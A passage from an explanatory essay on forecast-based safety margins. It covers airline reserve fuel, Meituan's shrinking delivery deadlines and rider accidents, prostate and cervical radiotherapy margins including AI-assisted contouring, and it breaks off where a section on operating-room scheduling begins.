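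A percentile also averages over good and bad days. If 1% of flights run short, many of them will be in the same storm, when the alternate airports are also busy. EASA warns that the statistic does not include that day's specific weather, especially if it is extreme, and recommends discretionary fuel in such cases. This complicates the hope that crews will add less fuel once they trust the model. Their extra fuel is wasteful on most days, but in a severe storm it covers conditions that are rare in the model's training data.

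Sometimes even extra fuel is not enough. According to *Three landing attempts in the storm, then the mayday* (Williams, 2026), a Ryanair flight from Pisa to Glasgow Prestwick on 3 October 2025 took on extra fuel for Storm Amy, but three attempts to land failed because of strong winds. The Boeing 737 reached Manchester with 363 kg of fuel, enough for about ten minutes of flying, against a final reserve of 1,101 kg. None of the 177 people on board was hurt.

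That flight landed safely because the law requires a final reserve in addition to all other fuel. The reserve is a fixed number of minutes, so a confident forecast cannot shrink it. If the model sets contingency fuel too low, the usual result is a diversion or an incident report, because the flight still has other fuel to use. Grand Forks had no comparable backup if its forecast was wrong. The reserve also makes the quantile easier to supervise, because landings that use part of it are rare but can be counted, and they are a sign that the margin above it is too thin.

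The Kleinman Center has proposed weakening this separation. It suggests that US regulators could explain how airlines may use part of the reserve in very unlikely situations, so that dispatchers feel less need to add fuel above the 99% figure. This would save fuel, but dispatchers would then count the reserve as part of the predicted margin. Prediction errors would more often cause flights to use some of their last 45 minutes of fuel, and the reserve would protect less against events missing from the models' data.

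## Food delivery in China: predicted times that became deadlines

Riders who deliver restaurant meals by electric scooter in Chinese cities have no equivalent of the reserve fuel that airlines must carry by law in case a flight burns more than predicted. When a platform's software predicts too short a time for an order, the rider can only arrive late or ride faster. Meituan, the largest platform, cut the longest time it allowed for a 3-kilometre delivery from 60 minutes in 2016 to 38 in 2018. Its main rival was Ele.me, since renamed Taobao Instant Commerce.

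### How Meituan sets a delivery time

Meituan delivers more than 60 million orders a day, according to *Meituan's Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World's Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network*. Chuang (2020) translated *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System*, an article based on the magazine Renwu's six-month investigation of the industry. Meituan's software usually gives a rider three to five orders at once. A rider with five orders has ten stops, and a slow kitchen or a full lift at one stop delays every order that follows.

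Meituan explained its timing in September 2021, weeks after seven government agencies had urged platforms to relax their deadlines. Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021) reports that the company calculates four estimates and uses the longest:

- a machine-learning estimate, based on the order's details and on local supply and demand
- a city time, which allows for geography, traffic and pandemic controls
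- a segment time, based on how long each stage typically takes: the cooking, the ride to the restaurant and the ride to the customer
- a distance time, based mainly on how far the rider has to go

Meituan calls the last three "protection times" because the machine-learning estimate can lengthen a deadline but cannot push it below them. How much they protect riders depends on how the company sets them. About half of all deliveries take longer than a typical one, so the longest of several typical times is not a quantile forecast. Meituan's rule doesn't give the probability that a delivery will take longer than the time allowed, whereas an airline that sets contingency fuel at the 95th percentile knows how often that fuel should run short. If the company bases a protection time on recent deliveries, that time will also get shorter when riders hurry.

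Meituan's engineers have also described training the arrival-time model to favour early arrivals, much as quantile regression for airline fuel favours a surplus. This should leave some slack in the estimate, but only for delays that are common in the records.

Platforms have a commercial reason to enforce predicted delivery times. Peking University HSBC Business School's *Faster Deliveries and Smarter Order Assignments for an On-Demand Meal Delivery Platform* (2021) analysed two months of 2015 orders in Hangzhou and found that late deliveries reduced a customer's future orders much more than early ones increased them. At the time of Renwu's investigation, a gig rider who arrived one minute late lost half the fee. Full-time riders worked for local stations, which had to keep late orders to about 3%. A station that missed this target could lose part of its income, and the lowest-ranked 10%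 of stations in each region risked closure.

### From 60 minutes to 38

A former Meituan station manager told Renwu that the company sent three "speed up" notices between 2016 and 2019. The maximum time allowed for a 3-kilometre delivery was 60 minutes in 2016, 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. In October 2019, an Ele.me rider in Beijing saw the limit for 2 kilometres drop from 32 minutes to 30.

Some of this reflected real progress. Meituan's engineers wrote in 2017 that better dispatching let four riders do the work of five. But the industry's average delivery time fell by only 10 minutes between 2016 and 2019, while Meituan's limit fell by 22 minutes in two years. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is an average over all distances and the second is a maximum for 3 kilometres. Still, it suggests that the limit fell faster than delivery times did, shrinking the margin.

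The shorter times also partly reflect riders' traffic violations. A rider in suburban Shanghai said that riding against traffic saved five minutes on almost every order. Meituan's navigation sometimes recommended this. A blogger who worked as a rider for a few days found that the app gave walking directions, which ignore the direction of traffic, and based its estimated time on that route.

### How rushing shortens the next deadline

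Software that estimates delivery times from past deliveries records a trip as fast even when the rider saved time by running a red light. Caixin's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants’ Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) calls the result a vicious cycle, in which riders race to meet a target and then face a shorter one.

A simple model shows when this happens. Suppose the platform sets each deadline three minutes above the average time riders took in the previous round, and riders aim to arrive four minutes early because a late order costs them half the fee. With a deadline of 40 minutes they take 36, so the next deadline is 39. They then take 35, and the deadline falls to 38. After ten rounds it is 30 minutes. If a lawful trip takes 34 minutes, then from the fourth round on riders have to break traffic rules to arrive four minutes early.

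The deadline falls in each round by the difference between the riders' margin and the platform's, until riders cannot go any faster. Riders therefore lower the deadline by being careful not to be late, and harsher penalties make it fall faster by giving them a reason to arrive even earlier. The deadline stops falling if the platform's margin is at least as large as the riders'.

False records can have the same effect. Some riders told Renwu that they marked orders as delivered while still waiting for a lift. Any model trained on those records would underestimate how long the last stage takes.

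Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the fall came from this loop. The station manager describes notices announcing large cuts, which look more like management decisions than gradual drift in a model. The loop probably made such cuts seem reasonable, since the records showed riders already arriving within the shorter time.

### Who pays when the estimate is wrong

When a delivery platform cuts the safety margin, the rider bears much of the remaining error, whereas the hospital storeroom manager who cuts the margin also has to deal with the shortage. During a storm in Hunan, one Meituan rider carried orders between his feet until two in the morning because the bags were full, and he was paid less than usual that month because so many orders were late. Rain delays every rider in a city on the same day, so the errors do not cancel out. Stations often refused leave in bad weather,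 and supervisors could assign orders by hand beyond the software's limit of 12 per rider.

The newsvendor rule explains why a platform might choose a short deadline even with an accurate forecast. Suppose a minute of unneeded time costs the platform 1 yuan in lost orders, and a minute of lateness costs everyone involved 9 yuan in total. The right protection level is 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. But if riders bear 8 of those 9 yuan through lost fees and injuries, lateness costs the platform only 1 yuan, and its best protection level is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, however well it knows the forecast's error.

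The platform's records can also hide how small the margin is, because a late rate of 3% looks like a protection level of 97% even if riders often meet the deadline only by taking risks. In China Media Group's *全国首创！江苏苏州外卖骑手等红灯不计入配送时间* (2026), a state radio report, a rider said that more than half of orders would be late if riders did not run red lights. One rider's estimate is weak evidence, and it is six years newer than Renwu's figure. If it is roughly right, though, the deadline is long enough for fewer than half of lawful trips.

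Pedestrians are harmed too. In February 2018 an Ele.me rider speeding on a road closed to scooters hit Li Mouqiu, a founder of emergency medicine in Shanghai, who died a month later.

### How far the deadlines explain the accidents

Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who has interviewed nearly 100 riders, told Renwu that shrinking delivery times were the most important cause of the growing number of accidents. Police statistics are less conclusive. Sina's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020) reports 117 accidents among Shanghai's parcel and food couriers in 2017, with 9 deaths and 134 injuries. Caixin reports 325 accidents in the first half of 2019, with 5 deaths and 324 injuries. Accidents per year rose more than fivefold, but deaths per year hardly changed. Five deaths are too few to rule out a doubling of the death rate, but they do rule out a fivefold rise.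 Police may have recorded more of the minor accidents in 2019, and orders were also growing, so these figures don't show how much deadlines contributed.

Riders would have a reason to hurry even without deadlines, because they earn a fee for each order. One Ele.me rider in Shanghai estimated that obeying every traffic law would halve the number of orders he could deliver.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues, in *Reducing Traffic Incidents in Meal Deliveries*, judge that time targets and penalties contribute more to speeding than riders' wish to earn. They base this on interviews and press reports from China, New York, Thailand, India and South Korea, and on their conversations with riders. In their mathematical model of the market, a government gets better results by penalising the platform for accidents than by penalising the rider. But the model assumes that riders never take longer than the promised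 time, so it is not evidence that deadlines cause speeding.

Deadlines very likely cause some of the accidents, since so many riders describe breaking rules to avoid being late, but the share is unknown. The best evidence comes from recent changes to the deadlines.

### More minutes and an arrival range, 2020 to 2022

Meituan apologised the day after Renwu's article appeared in September 2020 and promised riders eight more minutes per delivery, with longer times in dangerous weather. The eight minutes would raise the 2018 limit for 3 kilometres to 46 minutes, about the same as in 2017. Ele.me added a button that let customers offer five or ten more minutes, and many people criticised the button for passing the problem on to customers.

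Along with its four estimates, Meituan announced in 2021 that it would add time in abnormal situations, such as extreme weather, holiday surges and slow restaurants, and would show an estimated arrival range instead of an exact minute. A range makes it clear to customers that the forecast can be wrong. The exact minute had made some of them less patient. One customer told Renwu that he used to watch television happily while he waited, but now found the wait unbearable. The range helps riders only if an order doesn't count as late until the latest time in the range has passed.

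*How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) presents the riders' case as one of the forces behind the algorithm rules that China began to issue in 2021. In 2022 Meituan also introduced a mechanism that adds time for red lights and difficult roads, according to the Beijing News report *美团联合苏州公安上线“等灯停表”，北京等地已同步对接测试* (Qin, 2026). Meituan does not appear to have published how any of these changes affected accidents.

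### The end of late fines, 2025 to early 2026

In December 2024 Meituan promised to replace late fines with a points system by the end of 2025, and TechNode reported that it had already done so in 80 cities. Ele.me, by then Taobao Instant Commerce, introduced a similar score in 2025. *Delivery platform reforms prioritize riders' safety over speed* (Ji, 2026) dates the removal of late penalties to early 2026. A Beijing rider with over ten years' experience told Ji that the system used to give him up to 12 orders at a time with tight deadlines, and now limits him to six or seven.

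In *Ease the 'Electronic Whip' on Couriers* (Li, 2025), Shanghai traffic police officer Wang Haisu says the algorithm's effect on delivery times and pay had led riders to run red lights and ride against traffic. Li reports that violations and accidents fell after Ele.me revised its algorithm, but gives no figures.

Riders still lose points for lateness under the new system, and a rider told China Media Group that each station still has an on-time target that can affect income. Riders can now also be penalised for rushing. The Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation says in *对市十六届人大四次会议第1220号代表建议的答复* (2026), a reply to a city legislator, that Meituan limits the orders it gives to riders with low safety scores. This discourages dangerous riding, but it penalises the rider, whereas Zhang and colleagues' model supports penalising the platform.

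The Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation's other reply, *对市十六届人大四次会议第0958号代表建议的答复* (2026), sets out the limits on delivery deadlines. A national standard of December 2025 recommends that platforms assume an average speed of no more than 15 kilometres an hour, at which a 3-kilometre ride takes 12 minutes. A Shanghai industry code sets a minimum of 30 minutes for orders up to 3 kilometres and 45 minutes for those between 3 and 5. No law requires any minimum. A fixed minimum stops the loop because rushed trips cannot lower it, but Shanghai's minimum for a 3-kilometre order is eight minutes shorter than Meituan's 2018 limit.

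Riders now get more extra time in bad weather. A rider in Tianjin told Xinhua (*From deadlines to rest stops*, 2026) that the usual 30-minute limit on orders rose to about 50 minutes during heavy rain.

### Stopping the clock at red lights, August 2026

On 31 July 2026 Meituan and the Suzhou police began to pause riders' countdowns at red lights at about 1,100 junctions. The app measures each wait from the rider's position and live traffic-light data shared by the police, then adds it to the deadline of every order the rider is carrying. Meituan told Sixth Tone that it had previously estimated these waits from offline data and predictions (*China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights*, 2026), so a rider who met more red lights than average had to make up the difference. Riders no longer have to absorb this part of the forecast error. If Meituan removes the old average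 allowance from its base time, riders will gain no time on average, but an unlucky run of red lights will no longer make them late.

Pausing the delivery clock at red lights gives riders only a few extra minutes. In CCTV News' *缓解骑手“时间焦虑” 外卖“红灯停表”试点满月成效显著* (2026), one rider got an extra 2 minutes 9 seconds on one order and 4 minutes on the next. Over nearly a month, red-light violations by riders in urban Suzhou fell by 27.5% and crashes involving riders by 12.4%, compared with a period of the same length before the launch.

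Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 12.4% fall in crashes. Suzhou's riders had more than 6,800 crashes in the first half of 2026, or over 1,100 a month, about one for every ten riders over the six months. At that rate, the fall is about three times its standard error, though the evidence is somewhat weaker for the urban area alone. The bigger problem is that the police had no comparison group, so they couldn't separate the effect of the pause from that of other changes. The city also rewarded riders without violations and enforced rest after 12 hours, and the season may have mattered. More than 20 other cities are considering the pause, and comparing cities that adopt it early with those that adopt it later would give a much better estimate.

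One station's manager told Ziniu News that red-light running there had fallen by 20.9% from the month before (*美团骑手恳谈会在苏州举办， “红灯停表”上线20天，闯红灯率显著下降*, 2026). A rider there with ten years' experience admitted that he used to run red lights partly to take more orders and earn more, and partly because waiting a minute or two could make him late. He now runs them much less, which suggests that the deadline was a large part of his motive. But riders get the extra time only if the app's navigation is on, and experienced riders who know the streets often leave it off.

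Meituan expects the pause to cover more than a million riders by the end of 2026. The pause does not address delays caused by slow kitchens or by housing compounds that make riders leave their scooters at the gate, and CCTV News warns that riders may still try to make up that time on the road.

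## Prostate radiotherapy: better aim and narrower margins

One safety margin in radiotherapy is a layer of tissue around the tumour, usually a few millimetres thick, that the beam also treats in case the aim is slightly off. Clinics set its thickness with a published formula that gives the probability that the layer is thick enough. Meituan's timing rule gives no such probability. Daily scans have improved the aim, so clinics have thinned the layer. At one Belgian hospital, the layer may have become too thin before AI had any part in the treatment.

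### What the margin protects, and what it harms

A course of prostate radiotherapy can last more than seven weeks, but doctors usually plan it from a single scan. The prostate lies against the rectum and shifts as the rectum fills and empties. *Image-guided radiotherapy of the prostate using daily CBCT* (Maund, Benson and colleagues, 2014) cites measured shifts of up to 20 mm. On the planning scan, an oncologist outlines the tissue that must receive the full dose. Software then adds a safety margin around the outline and shapes the beams to fit the larger volume.

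If the margin is too small, part of the cancer can get less than the planned dose, and the surviving cells can grow back. If it is too large, more of the rectum and bladder receives a high dose, which can cause diarrhoea, incontinence and bleeding. The volume of the margin grows faster than its thickness. A prostate is roughly a sphere with a radius of 20 mm and a volume of 34 cm³. A 3 mm margin adds about 17 cm³ of mostly healthy tissue, a 6 mm margin adds 40 cm³, and a 10 mm margin adds 80 cm³, more than twice the volume of the prostate.

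### The van Herk formula

The usual rule, the van Herk formula, dates from 2000:

margin = 2.5 × Σ + 0.7 × σ

Σ is the standard deviation of the systematic errors, which arise during preparation and recur at every session. For example, if an oncologist draws the edge of the prostate 2 mm too far in, the beam will miss the same strip every day. σ is the standard deviation of the random errors, such as day-to-day changes in how the patient lies on the couch. Random errors blur the edge of the dose and partly average out, so σ has less than a third of the weight of Σ.

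With this margin, 90% of patients should receive at least 95% of the prescribed dose throughout the target. The multiplier is 2.5, rather than the 1.28 that gives 90% protection in the storeroom, because the target can be off in three dimensions at once. One reason to accept a lower level than the storeroom's 99% is that a wider margin exposes every patient to more radiation, while a slightly underdosed edge does not always lead to a relapse.

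Moran, Roche and colleagues (2026), in *Determination of institute-specific CTV-to-PTV prostate margins*, applied a fuller version of the formula at Cork University Hospital, which scans every patient before each session. Two oncologists outlined the same ten prostates twice each, and the spread between their outlines served as the outlining error. These are the errors towards the patient's head, in millimetres:

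| Source of error | Systematic | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing the outline | 1.94 | none |
| Rotation of the prostate | 1.19 | 0.82 |
| Movement during the session | 0.83 | 1.46 |
| Accuracy of the machine | 0.82 | 1.32 |
| Change in the prostate's shape | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Matching the daily scan to the plan | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Combined | 2.58 | 2.26 |

To combine independent errors, the team squared them, added the squares and took the square root. The simple formula then gives 2.5 × 2.58 + 0.7 × 2.26 = 6.45 + 1.58, or about 8 mm. The fuller version accounts for how the dose fades gradually at the beam's edge, which reduces the random part to 1.1 mm and the margin to 7.5 mm. In the other directions the team calculated 4 mm to each side, 7 mm towards the feet, 6 mm to the front and 5.5 mm to the back. Moran and colleagues compare these figures with a common current choice of 8 mm all round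 and 5 mm at the back. The calculated margin is thinner in every direction except towards the rectum, where it is half a millimetre thicker and clinics have the strongest reason to trim it.

Daily imaging improves the matching of the scan to the plan, but matching errors contribute almost nothing to this margin. If the matching error rose by half, the margin towards the head would grow by 0.8%, compared with about 27% for the same rise in the outlining error. Even with perfect aim and a motionless prostate, the outlining error alone would require a margin of 2.5 × 1.94 mm, or nearly 5 mm.

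### The warning from Brussels

At the university hospital UZ Brussel, Engels, Soete and colleagues (2014) looked back at 50 men with prostate cancer. Staff corrected the aim every day using images of markers implanted in each man's prostate. The first 25 men had margins of 3 mm to the sides, 5 mm at the front and back, and 4 mm towards the head and feet. The next 25 had 6 mm in every direction.

After five years, 74% of the men with the tighter margins were free of biochemical failure, compared with 96% of those with 6 mm margins. Biochemical failure is a rise in PSA, a protein that prostate cells release into the blood, and it suggests that the cancer has returned.

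Both groups had daily guidance, so if the margin caused the difference, the tighter one was too small to cover errors that the markers did not show. Markers show where the prostate is when the machine takes the image. Aligning them with the plan puts the middle of the prostate in the right place, but its edges may still be off. If the outline of the prostate in the plan is wrong, treatment repeats the mistake at every session, even when the markers are well aligned.

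The prostate can also tilt. *Intraprostatic Fiducials Compared with Bony Anatomy and Skin Marks* cites a study of 348 rotations that found a systematic standard deviation of 5.6° around the left–right axis. A 5.6° tilt moves a point 20 mm from the centre by about 2 mm, and shifting the patient in a straight line does not correct it. The prostate may also move again after imaging. The seminal vesicles, glands attached to the prostate and often included in the treatment, change position relative to the markers, so *Utilization of cone‐beam CT for reconstruction of dose distribution* suggests margins of 7 mm around the prostate but 10 mm around the vesicles.

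After five years, 75% of the men with a distended rectum on the planning scan were free of failure, compared with 89% of the others. If a full rectum only pushed the prostate forward, the markers would have revealed the shift and staff would have corrected it. It probably also tilts the prostate and bends the vesicles, so the plan is based on anatomy that is not typical of the patient. *Increased Risk of Biochemical and Clinical Failure for Prostate Patients* (Heemsbergen, Hoogeman and colleagues, 2007) had reported a similar pattern in a Dutch trial, where control was worse in men who had a large rectum at planning and whose cancer was likely to have reached the vesicles.

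The formula shows how a careful clinic could arrive at the Brussels margins. *Quantification of the margin required for treating intraprostatic lesions* averages several studies of the positioning and motion errors that remain after daily imaging. The systematic errors are 0.82 mm from side to side, 0.97 mm from front to back and 1.19 mm from head to foot, and the random errors are 1.46, 2.14 and 1.74 mm. These errors give margins close to those of the first Brussels group, while the full list of errors from Cork gives larger ones:

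| Direction | Formula, positioning and motion only | First 25 men | Formula, all errors at Cork | Next 25 men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side to side | 3.1 mm | 3 mm | 3.9 mm | 6 mm |
| Front and back | 3.9 mm | 5 mm | 5.6 to 6.1 mm | 6 mm |
| Head and feet | 4.2 mm | 4 mm | 7.1 to 7.5 mm | 6 mm |

The comparison is rough because the errors come from other hospitals, but the case resembles the storeroom manager's mistake of fitting the margin to an error figure that is too small. With errors like Cork's, the systematic error towards the head or feet would exceed a 4 mm margin in about one patient in nine, and a 6 mm margin in about one in 60. The underdosed strip would often be thin, so not all of those patients would relapse, and errors in this direction would explain only part of the gap between the two Brussels groups.

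A computer model can miss the same errors. Maund and colleagues took weekly scans of 18 patients and recalculated their plans with margins of 5, 4 and 3 mm. The predicted chance of controlling the tumour stayed at about 82%, and the predicted risk of rectal harm fell from 2.1% to 1.4%, so they concluded that 3 mm was achievable. But one oncologist drew every outline, and the scans were taken just before treatment, so the results don't account for outlining errors or movement during the session. The predicted benefit is also modest, with about seven in 1,000 men spared rectal harm. If a narrower margin let the cancer return in even seven more men per 1,000, it would do more harm than good, as most patients would consider a relapse worse.

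The Brussels study is weak evidence for the size of the effect. Each group had 25 men, so the percentages correspond to about six or seven relapses in one group and one in the other. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be between 3 and 41 percentage points. The hospital did not assign the margins at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways, including the staff's experience with the technique. Engels and colleagues report the effect of the margin only from an analysis of one factor at a time, whereas the effect of the distended rectum held up when they analyzed several factors together.

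### Trials that point the other way

The largest randomised comparison, reported in *A randomised assessment of image guided radiotherapy within a phase 3 trial* (Murray, Griffin and colleagues, 2020), was a British substudy of CHHiP, a large trial of radiotherapy schedules. It assigned 293 men at 16 centres to treatment without daily imaging, daily imaging with standard margins, or daily imaging with reduced margins. After five years, 91.1% of the men without daily imaging were free of failure, compared with 85.2% with imaging and standard margins and 93.1% with imaging and reduced margins.

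The men with reduced margins did at least as well as the others, which is reassuring. However, the confidence intervals overlap, and Murray and colleagues designed the substudy to measure side effects within each group, not to compare tumour control. The reduced margins were also not all tight. The plans used three target volumes with different doses, and the margins at the back shrank from 10, 5 and 0 mm to 6, 3 and 0 mm, so the outermost was still as wide as the margin that did well in Brussels.

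With reduced margins, the rectum and bladder received less radiation, but the benefit for patients was small. After two years, 5.8% of men with reduced margins had experienced bowel side effects of at least moderate severity, compared with 8.3% in each of the other groups. The improvement was clearer on one of three rating scales, where it had borderline statistical significance. Men in all three groups reported similar bowel and urinary function in questionnaires.

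According to Clarke (2026), in *RCMIGI trial supports feasibility of reduced margins in image-guided prostate radiotherapy*, investigators in the French RCMIGI trial randomly assigned 30 men to standard margins and 44 to reduced margins plus Calypso. Calypso follows electromagnetic transponders in the prostate while the beam is on, so it detects movement during the session that a single image cannot show. Late urinary side effects of at least moderate severity affected 6.8% of the men with reduced margins and 19.2% of the others. Bowel side effects were more common with reduced margins, at 4.6% versus 0%. Two years after treatment, men with reduced margins also reported milder urinary symptoms. The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of Late Toxicity Following Intensity-Modulated Radiotherapy and Two Image-Guided Strategies*, lists it as open-label, so the men knew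 which treatment they had when they rated their symptoms.

Clarke's headline calls the result support for reduced margins, but the figures on cancer control are less comforting:

| Study | Patients (narrower, wider) | Control with narrower margins | Control with wider margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues, not randomised | 25, 25 | 74% | 96% |
| Murray and colleagues, randomised | 108, 137 | 93.1% | 85.2% |
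| RCMIGI, randomised | 44, 30 | 82.1% | 100% |

The confidence interval for the 82.1% runs from 56.9% to 93.3%, so the gap could be large or mostly chance. A trial would need more than 400 men in each group to reliably detect a fall in control from 95% to 90%. None of these studies is close to that size, and a trial that finds fewer side effects in 74 men gives little evidence about whether the margin still covers the cancer.

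In *Degree of Rectal Distension Seen on Prostate Radiotherapy Planning CT Scan*, Silverman, Johnson and colleagues (2016) dispute the other finding from Brussels. They measured the rectum on the planning scans of 172 consecutive patients, who had daily and then weekly imaging during treatment, and followed them for a median of six years. Rectal distension had no significant effect on relapse, and they suggest that regular imaging removes the risk. Their sample is more than three times the size of the Brussels sample. But the patients had an older form of radiotherapy, which another clinic delivered with margins of 1 to 2 cm. A wide margin would cover errors caused by a full rectum, so both studies may be right.

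That other clinic's comparison, *Improvement in toxicity in high risk prostate cancer patients*, also found fewer side effects and no apparent loss of cancer control after the clinic introduced daily imaging and cut its margins to 5–7 mm. According to the paper's conclusion, however, the result may depend on how the clinic carried out the treatment. Overall, the evidence supports margins of about 6 mm with daily imaging. The evidence for 3 or 4 mm is much weaker, unless the clinic also reduces the errors that remain after imaging.

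### A new plan every day, drawn with AI

Online adaptive radiotherapy aims to reduce more of those errors. The clinic makes a new plan at each session for the anatomy it finds that day, instead of moving the patient to fit an old plan. Until recently this took too long to do while a patient lay on the couch. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Potential of margin reduction for cervical cancer radiotherapy*, describe how AI shortened the work at a cancer centre in Guangzhou:

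1. The treatment machine takes a scan, and staff align it with the original planning scan.
2. A deep-learning model turns the rather poor daily scan into an image of planning quality.
3. AI software outlines the bladder, rectum, bowel and other healthy organs. A separate program bends the original outline of the target to fit the day's anatomy.
4. An oncologist reviews all the outlines and corrects them.
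5. The software adds the margin and calculates a new plan, usually within five minutes.
6. After staff approve the plan, a second scan checks whether the patient has moved, and a robotic couch corrects shifts of more than 1 mm.

Clinics usually add 15 to 20 mm around the target in cervical cancer, because the womb moves as the bladder fills. Li and colleagues used 3 mm for 15 patients, in sessions that averaged 25 minutes. The new plans covered the target and its margin as intended in 99.2% of the 375 sessions. A fixed plan with a 5 mm margin would have done so in 75.0%. Twelve weeks after treatment, scans and examinations showed no remaining cancer in any of the 15 patients, and none had severe bowel side effects.

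Li and colleagues calculate that the van Herk formula would have required 7.5 mm and argue that it overstates the error when the plan changes daily. They are right about motion between sessions, which a new plan removes. But their test assumed each day's corrected outline was accurate, so a misplaced outline would still have counted as fully covered. Twelve weeks is also too short to detect the kind of relapse seen over five years in Brussels. Even 15 successes out of 15 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 18%. The centre has started a randomised trial.

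Drawing a new outline every day could make outlining errors less harmful, because the formula multiplies errors that vary from day to day by 0.7 instead of 2.5. The multiplier is still 2.5 if the software makes the same error each day and the oncologist doesn't correct it. The size of a safe margin therefore depends on how well oncologists correct the software's outlines.

### How well doctors correct the outline

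*Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, 2026) tested this at University Hospital Essen with scans of patients with bladder cancer. Two programs, both guided by AI outlines of the bladder and rectum, transferred the target from one scan to a later one. The researchers picked 13 places where the results differed by more than 5 mm and a nearby landmark, such as a bone, showed the correct position. Thirteen physicians then corrected the outlines without knowing which program had drawn them.

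In 151 of 169 comparisons, the outline that was worse before correction was still worse afterwards. The physicians changed the worse outline more than the better one in 119 comparisons, but not by enough. On average, about 70% of the program's error remained. The most effective physician left 43%, and at least one left all of it. Physicians with more than two years of experience in outlining did somewhat better than newer colleagues.

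An outline that is 5 mm off would therefore still be about 3.5 mm off after a typical check, which is more than the whole margin in the cervical study. This resembles the pattern in the experiments on confident AI advice, although here the physicians had the original scan beside them and were clearly asked to find errors. After the physicians' combined corrections, three of the 13 places would have received less than 95% of the dose with a 3 mm margin, two with 5 mm and one with 7 mm. Guberina and colleagues conclude that the bladder needs a 7 mm margin. Standard treatment without daily replanning uses more than 10 mm, so AI still allows a narrower margin.

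That estimate is cautious in one way, since the researchers chose places where the programs disagreed most. These made up only about 1.4% of the target, and elsewhere the programs typically differed by less than 2 mm. But the estimate rests on 13 places in the scans of a few patients at one hospital. The study had no group of physicians who drew the outline from scratch, so it cannot show whether AI makes the final outline better or worse than hand drawing.

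AI outlines could also make the margin formula give too small a margin. Cork measured its outlining error from the disagreement between oncologists, and Guberina and colleagues cite observations that physicians disagree less when they all start from an AI outline. If that halved the measured disagreement at Cork, the formula would reduce the margin towards the head from 7.5 to about 6 mm. But part of the agreement would come from everyone accepting the same mistake, so the margin would shrink without a matching improvement in accuracy. A comparison with landmarks, as in Essen, avoids this problem.

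### A margin that widens when the patient moves

Some clinics have looked for ways to use a narrow margin without relying on it for every patient. In *Long-term results of a study using individualized planning target volumes*, Chu, Loblaw and colleagues (2015) reported on prostate patients who each had a small individualized margin. University Medical Center Utrecht goes further and changes the margin during treatment if the patient's prostate moves too much.

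The hospital uses a machine that combines an MRI scanner with a radiotherapy beam. Van den Berg, Zachiu and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstructed dose and geometric coverage for tight margins using intrafraction re-planning*, followed 128 men with prostate cancer who received their whole dose in five sessions. Staff made a new plan at the start of each session and delivered it in two halves. A scan during the first half showed how far the prostate had moved, and they adjusted the second half to match. These corrections allowed margins of 3 mm at the front and back and 2 mm in the other directions.

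With so few sessions, random errors have less chance to average out. *Investigating Setup Error Differences between Conventional and Ultra‐Hypofractionated Whole Pelvis Radiation Therapy* gives a correction that moves part of the random error into the systematic term, replacing Σ² with Σ² + σ²/N and σ² with σ²(1 − 1/N) for N sessions. With Cork's errors and five sessions, this correction raises the simple formula's margin only from 8.0 to 8.3 mm, but a session with a large error matters more when it delivers a fifth of the dose.

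Utrecht's safeguard is a "traffic light" based on the movement that remained after these corrections in the first three sessions. Green means the patient keeps the narrow margin. Orange in the third session means staff also check the fourth. Red means the patient gets a margin of about 5 mm for all remaining sessions. Of the 128 men, 114 finished with the narrow margin and 14 had a red light. The prostates of those 14 moved 1.9 mm on average, compared with 1.0 mm in the others.

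The researchers reconstructed the dose that the 14 men had received. The goal was for 99% of the target to get at least 34.4 gray (the unit of radiation dose), which is 95% of the prescription. Eight men reached that goal. When the researchers recalculated the later sessions with the narrow margin, only four did. The switch to the wider margin had little effect on the dose to healthy organs. It raised the median high dose to the rectum from 34.2 to 35.0 gray, against a limit of 38, and no patient exceeded the limits for the rectum or bladder.

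The rule works as a safeguard because it tests the assumption behind the narrow margin for each patient. A margin of 2 to 3 mm is adequate if the prostate stays nearly still, and the scans show within days whether it does. In Brussels, evidence that the margin might be too small came from relapses years later, too late to change the treatment. The hospital also fixed the response in advance, so staff do not have to argue for a wider margin in each case. Li and colleagues propose a similar rule for cervical cancer, which would require a new plan when the bladder's volume is more than 30% off.

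The traffic light still misses some errors because it responds only to movement, so an outline in the wrong place can stay green through all five sessions. It also comes too late for some patients. Six of the 14 switched in the fourth session and two in the last, after they had received most of the dose. One man's prostate moved 11.7 mm during the second half of a session because he urgently needed to urinate, and no later margin could restore the dose it missed. Van den Berg and colleagues conclude that narrow margins are safe for at least 95% of patients, but that figure includes the eight men who reached the goal after a red light. Without the switch, the figure would be about 92%, assuming that everyone with a green light reached the goal.

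The hospital could start everyone at 5 mm, then narrow the margin after two or three steady sessions. That would protect the early sessions, but the 89% who never needed the wider margin would receive a somewhat higher rectal dose. Van den Berg and colleagues instead expect to loosen the criteria for a red light as they gain experience. That would leave more patients on the narrow margin, so the hospital would need to keep reconstructing the doses of patients who stay on green to check whether the looser rule still identifies those who move.

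## Operating rooms: scheduling by predicted length of surgery

Hospitals build two safety margins into a day's surgery schedule. One is slack, the free time between the expected end of one operation and the start of the next. The other is the extra time patients spend at the hospital because they arrive early, which lets the team bring in the next patient as soon as the room is free. Both depend on a forecast of how long each operation will take, and some hospitals now use machine-learning predictions instead of their schedulers' estimates.

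When an operation overruns, the next patient waits, and the staff work overtime if the whole day runs late. In severe cases the hospital cancels the last operation. When an operation ends early, the room and its team stand idle unless the next patient is ready. *Development and Evaluation of an Operative Case Length Prediction Model* (Rosenthal, Perron and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that each minute of operating-room time costs $36 to $37.

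Asking patients to arrive early protects the hospital from that idle time but makes patients wait longer. Under the newsvendor rule, a hospital that put no value on patients' time would ask everyone to come very early, much as a delivery platform that doesn't bear the consequences of lateness sets short deadlines.

### The trial at Memorial Sloan Kettering

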